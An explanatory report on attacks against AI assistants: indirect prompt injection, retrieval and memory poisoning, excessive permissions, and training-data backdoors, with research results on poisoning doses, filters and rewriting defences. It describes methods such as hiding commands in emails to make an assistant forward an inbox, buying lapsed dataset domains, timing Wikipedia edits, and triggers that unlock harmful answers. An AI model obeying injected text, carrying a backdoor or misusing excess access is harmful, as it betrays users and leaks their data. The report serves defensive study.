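# Security risks of human-assisted AI assistants: data poisoning and excessive permissions

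## What is a human-assisted AI assistant, and where can it be attacked?

A human-assisted AI assistant is an AI system that acts on a person's request and leaves the person to use, check or approve the result. Examples include chatbots that answer questions and office software features that summarise a file or draft a reply. Most run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

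Such assistants carry two security risks. In data poisoning, an attacker alters data that a model learns from, retrieves or remembers in order to change its behaviour, for example by planting a false price in a document that the assistant will later read. Excessive permission is access that the assistant has but does not need for its task, such as the ability to delete files when the user only wants a summary. Both risks also apply to AI systems that work with less supervision, so the risk measured in the human-assisted system can serve as a baseline for judging a more autonomous version.

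### What the person does

The user starts the task, reads the answer and approves any action the assistant proposes. Microsoft describes this routine for Copilot Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks in several steps. The user describes the task, follows the steps as they appear and can interrupt at any point. Cowork waits for the user's approval before it sends an email or schedules a meeting.

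An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It may or may not ask for approval, so some agents are also human-assisted assistants. People in the field use the word "agent" loosely, and Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI's wording stresses independence, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a working description that covers any system that uses external tools for goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. This would include an email assistant that asks before every step. For security, the label matters less than whether an action waits for a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems in much this way, by whether the user collaborates,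 approves or only observes.

Many products offer both modes. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork lists "action approval", a pause before a sensitive step, and the "scheduled prompt", a recurring task that starts at a set time without a user typing a request. In November 2026, Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) announced a further product, Autopilot. Quickenden's *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (2026) explains that the user gives it a name and a goal, and it keeps working in the background. Customers needed early access, an extra licence or both to use it, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). A claim that "Copilot" is safe or unsafe means little unless we know which mode was tested.

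### One request, step by step

An office assistant might read one employee's email and shared files, answer questions, and draft replies for the employee to approve. If a supplier writes to ask whether the company will renew its contract, the employee can ask the assistant what the company pays now and have it draft a reply.

Microsoft says that when its Copilot receives a prompt, it searches the user's emails, chats and documents for relevant material, sends that material to the language model together with the prompt, and returns the response to the app.

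The model was trained long before the employee typed anything. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token across a large body of text, much of it from the public internet. Later stages, called post-training, turned this raw model into an assistant or agent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a typical sequence in which the model learns first from ideal answers that people have written, then from people's comparisons of rival answers. An attacker can interfere with these stages remotely. NIST notes that some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a listed domain can change what the next developer downloads. The employee's company often takes a finished model from a developer and has no part in its training.

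Nothing in that training covers this particular contract, so the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model as evidence. Here a search finds the contract, last year's invoice and the supplier's email, and the software copies the relevant passages into the model's context, the text from which the model predicts its answer. The model itself does not change. Anyone who can email the employee or edit the shared folder can add text that the assistant may retrieve. If the assistant also searches the web, anyone with a web page can do the same.

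Many assistants also store a memory of earlier conversations. This one has noted that the employee likes short replies and that the finance department approves contracts above a certain sum. An outsider normally cannot open this memory, but the assistant may add content to it from an email it has just processed.

To put the draft into the mailbox, the assistant needs a tool, which is a function in another program that the model can call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which AI systems find and call outside tools and data sources. The model produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, in this case a recipient and the text of the draft. The surrounding software passes the request to an MCP server, which carries it out. Under the July 2026 version, the server can first reply with a request for user input, such as a confirmation, and the software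 then repeats the call with the user's reply attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the same release notes, the main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

The assistant's tools rely on credentials, the digital keys that open the mail server or the file store. Even a simple set-up can involve many parties. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the host application, its clients, the MCP servers, the authorization servers and the databases or services at the far end. The assistant's access is everything its credentials open, and each permission allows one operation on one resource, such as reading one mailbox. Permissions are often granted in bulk. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, so that employees inherit access through their existing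 company groups. This saves everybody time, but it also means that an assistant can gain access without anyone asking what the employee's tasks require.

The answer and the draft then appear on the employee's screen for approval. By this point, the training data, the documents and the memory have already shaped the text.

### Data and instructions in one stream

The model receives the developer's rules, the employee's request, the memory notes and the supplier's email as one continuous text. The email is data for the model to read and report on, but if a sentence in it is phrased as a command, the model may carry it out.

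Engineers have seen this fault before. The security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that in the 1960s, a caller could get a free call by whistling at 2,600 hertz into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as voices. Engineers fixed this with a redesigned system, standard by the 1980s, that gave the signals a separate channel. Databases have had a related problem called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

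Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent defence, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A parameterised query fixes in advance which part is the command and which is the value, and the database engine never executes the value. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no mechanism for separating commands from values. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a go-between that outsiders can manipulate into misusing its privileges.

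Developers tag each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train the model to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects those tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from that activity. Because only the tags differed, the probe could not learn from anything else. They then placed text that sounded like a user's request inside tool tags. For three of the models, the probe classed it as user text with an average probability of 79 to 88 per cent. How a passage sounds and how it is tagged seem to affect the same internal feature, and when they conflict, the sound tends to have more influence.

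The probe's readings also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data and recorded the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker intended. The rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 per cent where it found the most. This is only a correlation, but a second experiment on a related attack suggests a cause. When the researchers reworded the hostile text to remove the style it imitated but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

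Models can tell data from instructions to some extent. The attack tests used OpenAI models from 2025, and in one test plain injected commands succeeded only 0 to 2 per cent of the time against all but one model. But this separation is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that the training did not cover. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends delimiters and role labels as engineering practice but denies that they form a hard security boundary.

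Part of the difficulty is that, as Schneier observes, people want data to affect what a language model does. Suppose the supplier's email asks for an answer by Friday, with a copy to its accounts office. A good assistant would reflect both requests in the draft. These are harmless instructions from an outsider, but a formatting rule can't be used to distinguish them from harmful ones.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

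An attacker's text can enter the office assistant at several moments, and it goes on working for very different lengths of time.

| Attack | When the text enters | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning | During pretraining or post-training, before the company receives the model | As long as the model stays in use, unless further training removes the effect |
| Retrieval poisoning | Any time before the question, in a document store or on a web page | Until someone removes the document; it acts only when a search fetches it |
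| Memory poisoning | During an earlier conversation | Until someone deletes or corrects the memory |
| Indirect prompt injection | When the assistant reads the content | Often a single task, unless the text stays in a source or enters memory |

Training poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular word, string of characters or situation. A model with a backdoor could work properly for the employee for months and misbehave only when a certain company name comes up. The same backdoor would affect every other customer using that model.

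*ER-MIA* (2026) notes that retrieval poisoning doesn't require retraining the model. The office equivalent is somebody replacing the price list in the shared folder with a false one. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that hostile text can sit in a knowledge base well before anyone asks the relevant question, and that a single document can affect every user whose query retrieves it.

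Memory poisoning plants false facts or instructions in what the assistant stores between conversations. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), the system supplies memory to the model as trusted context, and the effect lasts as long as the memory does. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes poisoned memory, which influences every later interaction, from a poisoned document, which acts only if a search fetches it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory attacks, suggests that this difference depends on how the memory works. In Letta, a memory system with a block of notes that the model always receives, an instruction from an email in session 1 was still in the supplied text before session 20. Memora instead searches its memory. The search picked out 12 harmless facts, and the poison came in through one of 7 linked episodes.

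In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from a stranger contains hidden instructions to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. This could happen to the office assistant if it were able to send mail. Microsoft warns Cowork users of the same danger and asks them to monitor results closely.

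Poisoning means altering data, and injection means supplying text that works as a command, so one attack can involve both. The false price list is only poisoning, because it contains no command. The model uses it as evidence, as intended, and gives a wrong answer. If the assistant obeys a hidden command in an email once and stores no false record, the attack is only injection. An email that makes the assistant save a false bank account number in its memory is both, because the injected command poisons the memory. The difference matters for defence because a filter that only detects commands will miss the price list.

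### Access without an attacker

An assistant can have excessive permissions, and do harm with them, without any attacker. Suppose the IT department lets the office assistant send mail and delete files, although its work requires only reading and drafting. If the model confuses two suppliers with similar names, it could send one supplier's prices to the other. The risks of agents described by the Frontier Model Forum include cases like this, where a system pursues a harmless request in a way the user did not intend. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also warns that a confused model with write access may take high-impact actions. It refers to "excessive agency", the term that OWASP, a software-security organisation, uses for the wider problem of a model with too much ability to call functions or reach other systems.

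A common safeguard limits the assistant to what its user can access. Microsoft states that Copilot can reference only work content that the user is already authorized to see. This should keep an employee's assistant out of a colleague's private files. It does much less to limit access to what a task requires, because an employee may have accumulated years of mail and shared folders, and a question about one contract needs very little of that. The stricter standard is usually called least privilege, the principle that a program or person should hold only the permissions its task requires.

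Permissions also determine how much damage a successful attack can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an injection that produces misleading text in a chat system can cause data theft or irreversible actions in a system with tools. If the office assistant can only draft replies, a hostile email may corrupt a draft, but the employee still has a chance to catch it. If the assistant can send mail without asking, the same email could cause it to forward the entire inbox to a stranger.

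## How does poisoned training data plant hidden behaviour in a model?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without having access to it. The developer's training program processes poisoned documents like any other text, and training on them can create the backdoor.

### How a backdoor forms

In pretraining, the training program feeds the model text and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that come next. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those tokens more probable.

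Suppose an attacker publishes pages of ordinary prose in which a rare string of characters is followed by nonsense. The ordinary prose has no unusual effect on the model, since millions of clean pages contain similar prose with sensible continuations. But the rare string appears almost nowhere else, so each time the model trains on it, nonsense becomes more probable after that string, and hardly any clean page counteracts this. After enough repetitions, the string triggers nonsense. Without the string, the model writes much as it would have if the attacker had published nothing, because clean text has shaped nearly all its other predictions.

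Clean text can even help a backdoor to form. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied this in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself even when the text doesn't show them. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fresh copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have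 this effect.

Their explanation is statistical. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so nothing in the data settles which of them goes with German. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change to the weights, which here is the task. The clean lists pair the same task with no German, and that leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a ridge regression, a method of fitting data that penalises large coefficients:

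L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the fraction of the trait that appears on chat prompts with the trigger, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. Those constants are illustrative, so the closeness to 72 per cent is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also fails to explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. However, it could explain why the same examples can be harmless in one training set and plant a backdoor in another.

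### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually test a model on standard questions, none of which contains the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested the model on eight public benchmarks. No score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point.

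A tester who suspects a backdoor still has to find the trigger, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token strings. Trying a string close to the trigger may not help either. When Souly and colleagues tested strings that resembled the real trigger, their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally. Pythia responded to some similar strings just after the poisoning. Further training on clean text soon corrected this, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly, so for a time clean training made the backdoor harder to find.

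The trigger can be the length of the input rather than a particular string, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). Ninety poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an average attack success rate of 91 per cent, and one backdoored model lost less than 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs. Searching the data for strange words would not reveal this kind of trigger.

### How outside text gets into a training set

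Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy a web domain that it lists, as in NIST's example. Many image datasets consist of web addresses with captions, and some of those domains lapse. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the image datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Researchers bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the set, in a private copy of LAION-400M. The attack made a model trained on that copy misclassify the targeted image 60 per cent of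 the time.

Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site. The program that takes these snapshots visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the visit. The attacker's text then stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the domain attack on two of the datasets and found none. They also warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten datasets they had examined adopted integrity checks, which let downloaders detect changes by comparing each item with a published digital fingerprint. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding new edits back for a while. The $60 is therefore a past price for control of part of an image dataset, and a poor guide to the cost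 of corrupting a language model today.

### 72 models and 250 documents

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require even more. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

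The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount in separate runs, giving eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each of the resulting 24 set-ups three times, producing 72 models.

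The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor against a model's safety rules can be measured only after post-training has taught the model those rules.

They measured gibberish by perplexity, a standard gauge of how predictable a text is to a model. For a passage of N tokens it is

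perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. The team took 300 clean passages, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the two. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that level the text had visibly broken down.

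The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
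|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If share were what counted, the largest model should have needed some 5,400 documents.

The backdoors varied in strength. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model trained with 250 poisoned documents ended with a perplexity rise of about 240, against 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the four sizes finished much closer together. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear, as rising perplexity, after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full set contained 250 or 500. This is consistent with the failure of the runs that used only 100.

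The larger models were also trained on more clean data, so the main comparison changes both model size and the amount of clean data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out the dilution. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, and in those runs the amount of clean text made little difference. But they cover only the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models.

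The team also taught the Pythia model a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more of them in total when the team packed many into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that planting a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments, however many poisoned examples each one uses.

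### Poisoning at the fine-tuning stage

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often get some of the data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary requests, harmful requests that were refused, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and were answered in full. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant this behaviour.

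They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the German-switching version, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to raise the success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted an equation to these runs in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that equation, a hundredfold increase in data requires only about five more poisoned examples. The team warns that small changes in the data can produce a different equation, so the slow growth is a safer conclusion than the exact form.

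The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on other training choices. It fell from 90 to 20 when the team raised GPT-3.5's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to 16 times the lowest setting they tried. The order of the training data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data if everything else about the training stays the same.

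### Number or share?

The poisoned share of the training data does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on data with varying amounts of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity. C and a varied with model size and training time. Other things being equal, an attacker would need ten times the poison to do the same damage to a model trained on ten times the data.

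TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a protest movement whose members publish misleading material in the hope of making future chatbots useless. The 250-document result offers little support for this plan, because it concerns only one response to one trigger.

A backdoor is different because most clean documents lack the trigger and so do little to undo what the model has learned about it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) studies a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. As the poisoned share falls, the trigger has to be stronger to have the same effect. The required strength grows with the inverse square root of the share if the neuron cannot learn new features, but only with the inverse fourth root if it can. If the share drops by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger for a neuron with fixed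 features, but only 10 times stronger for one that learns new ones. The paper presents this as a mechanism behind the near-constant number, but it is at most a partial explanation because the required strength still rises as the share falls.

In the German number-list experiment, both the number and the share of poisoned examples mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, the attack required about 500 poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000, German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and disappeared when all of it was. They also cite earlier work on poisoned human preference ratings, another kind of post-training data, in which a general-purpose backdoor failed when less than about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. The finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of examples therefore applies to particular attacks, not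 to poisoning in general.

### How far the 250 figure reaches

Press reports soon turned the result into a general rule. PC Gamer's headline said that 250 malicious documents are "all it takes", regardless of model size. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this much corrupted data can disrupt models of any size. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* told business readers that just 250 documents open a backdoor in a large language model, without mentioning the gibberish or the model sizes tested.

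The researchers were partly responsible for this overstatement. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-authored the study, announced it with the phrase "regardless of model size or training data volume", which is accurate only within the range they tested. Anthropic was more careful and wrote in its post that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. ITPro quoted two passages from that post but omitted this caveat.

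The models were small by current standards. Carlini and colleagues put the optimal training set for a model of 500 billion parameters at 11 trillion tokens, 42 times the largest set in the experiment. The flat trend up to 13 billion parameters is a reason to worry about 500-billion-parameter models, but the experiment did not test any that large.

The attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of a large sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor or non-English text. Together, these figures give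 a 0.13 per cent chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments were readable questions and answers of about 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were long and full of nonsense. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test, this removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

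Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using 250 documents to try to make an agent run a malicious command. After clean post-training, the success rate was zero at all three model sizes, although far larger doses did work. These were single runs, and the test differed from the gibberish experiment in both the behaviour and the later training, so it cannot show which difference caused the failure.

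Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor only during pretraining, before the stages that turn a model into an assistant, so their results don't show whether it would survive those stages. They followed the German-switching backdoor through later training. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it, and fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost removed it from Pythia. That fine-tuning trained directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer could do only after working out what the attacker had planted.

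## Can poisoned training data be filtered out or trained away?

Poisoned training data can sometimes be filtered out or trained away. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted can still choose sources carefully, filter the data, rewrite it, train the model further on clean data and audit the result. These measures work best against poison that looks odd in the data or produces a fixed output, but poison that resembles ordinary text is much harder to stop.

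### Choosing the sources

Choosing sources carefully can keep poison out even when the developer doesn't know what it looks like. This is easier in post-training than in pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies often check their post-training data by hand, whereas pretraining datasets are too large for anyone to read. Even a respected source can be poisoned. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in time for a snapshot. Wikipedia supplies 4.3 per cent of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so Zhang and colleagues calculate that this attack alone could reach about 0.27 per cent of the data. A digital fingerprint would not expose the edits, because it detects only changes made after a file is published.

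*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, recommends checking where data and models come from. But it describes vetting all the outside material an organisation uses as impractical for any single organisation. A company that buys a finished assistant can do even less vetting.

### Filtering

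A filter needs a feature that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text could catch gibberish, and that a toxicity filter could catch some examples of harmful answers. They doubt that common filters would stop a page that favors one brand of printer over another, because it is ordinary English. Stricter rules would also remove legitimate text.

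In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on poisoned data that is especially hard to spot. Their fine-tuning datasets consisted of short, harmless-looking answers to general questions, but models trained on them came to favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. The four main models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They almost never named the targets after training on clean data, but training on poisoned data raised the rate substantially in nearly every combination of model and target.

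The team tried eleven defences on the data. One was a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. Two counted unusually frequent words, and two used a language model as a judge. Each pair had a basic version and an "oracle" version, which used knowledge of the attack that a real defender wouldn't have. Another defence paraphrased every answer. Four more looked for suspicious patterns in numerical representations of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples.

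The word counts and judges flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. Their basic versions flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset, so they were hardly detecting the poison. The same methods worked better on cruder attacks. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that contained an inserted nonsense word. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the oracle judge caught every poisoned example, but the word count caught none.

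The table gives the share of answers from GPT-4.1 Mini that named the target after three of the defences.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Oracle judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the Reagan effect by more than two thirds, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they describe the reductions from paraphrasing and the oracle judge as marginal. But paraphrasing increased the effect for the United Kingdom, so a developer could not depend on it. The classifier eliminated the Stalin effect in the same model but left the other three effects between 34 and 56 per cent.

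The threat is narrower than it appears from these figures, because every example in the main datasets was poisoned. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. In a test on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. By contrast, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied needed a near-constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. An attacker would therefore need to supply much of the fine-tuning data, as a contractor might, and a developer could weaken the attack by mixing in data from other suppliers. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything that the automated filters missed.

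### Rewriting

A developer can also rewrite every training example, which avoids deciding which ones are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a method called open-book benign rewriting. For each training example, a search finds similar examples in a trusted collection of harmless text. A language model uses these and the original to write a safe version, and the developer fine-tunes only on the new versions.

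They tested this on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of backdoor, each of which made a model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The table compares average attack success rates. The running times cover rewriting, training and testing for one of the backdoors on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
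| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without reference examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning process | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |

Open-book rewriting added 38.5 per cent to the running time. When Halloran and Bhatt applied it to a clean dataset, it did not lower any model's average score on seven standard benchmarks. But the attack remained dangerous after rewriting, as it still succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time, and 44.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

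Poison without a trigger was harder for most rewriting methods to counter. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models on 5,000 examples, 2 per cent of which were harmful. Without a defence, the models then complied with 57 to 76 per cent of harmful requests. The two Llama models had complied with less than 3 per cent before the poisoning. Paraphrasing made no useful difference to the Llama models, while open-book rewriting reduced compliance to between 26 and 35 per cent in all four models.

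Paraphrasing nearly halved the success of the triggered backdoors, so its failure against Phantom Transfer probably has more to do with the poison than with the method. In the backdoor datasets, the harm is visible in individual examples, and a rewriter that removes a harmful answer or changes the trigger breaks the link that the model would have learned. In Phantom Transfer, each answer is already harmless, so a rewriter has nothing obvious to correct. Draganov and colleagues suggest that subtle patterns of wording and framing across many answers may cause the effect. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning could preserve enough of those patterns. This is still a hypothesis because they have not identified the features responsible.

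Halloran and Bhatt also prove, for a simplified description of the rewriter, that reference examples make harmless output more likely. The proof concerns the rewritten text, so it gives little assurance about a dataset that harms the model even though its text is harmless. Neither team tried open-book rewriting on the Phantom Transfer data. Graf and colleagues found that most planted false claims survive rewriting, which also suggests that rewriting is a limited defense, since a rewriter designed to preserve meaning will tend to preserve false claims too.

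### Training on clean data afterwards

Most developers train a model further after pretraining, whether or not they suspect poisoning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this routine post-training removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data. They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more probable.

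Three of the four planted behaviours survived this training. A trigger still made the models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt. Another trigger made them repeat the private text in their context, and in models above 1 billion parameters this leaked more than a handcrafted attack on a clean model did. The models also still favoured certain products or false facts in comparisons, without any trigger. The fourth behaviour, a backdoor for answering harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

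The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned, which is about a million tokens, or a little over twice the amount in the 250-document experiment. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations to help it survive. But their result makes it unsafe to assume that normal post-training removes a gibberish backdoor.

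In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor later, during fine-tuning, in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and the researchers replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of these examples (2 per cent) gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent. Clean preference training then reduced the rate to near zero in all four models, both with DPO and with PPO, a method in which a separate reward model scores the answers.

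The result changed when the researchers poisoned the preference data as well. For the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the DPO data gave a success rate of 100 per cent. Poisoning only the refusals, even 4 per cent of them, gave a rate of zero after clean DPO, while poisoning only 1.5 per cent of the DPO data gave 92.8 per cent, so the attack depended mostly on the DPO data. With PPO, poisoning 5 per cent of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models the attack largely succeeded when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned.

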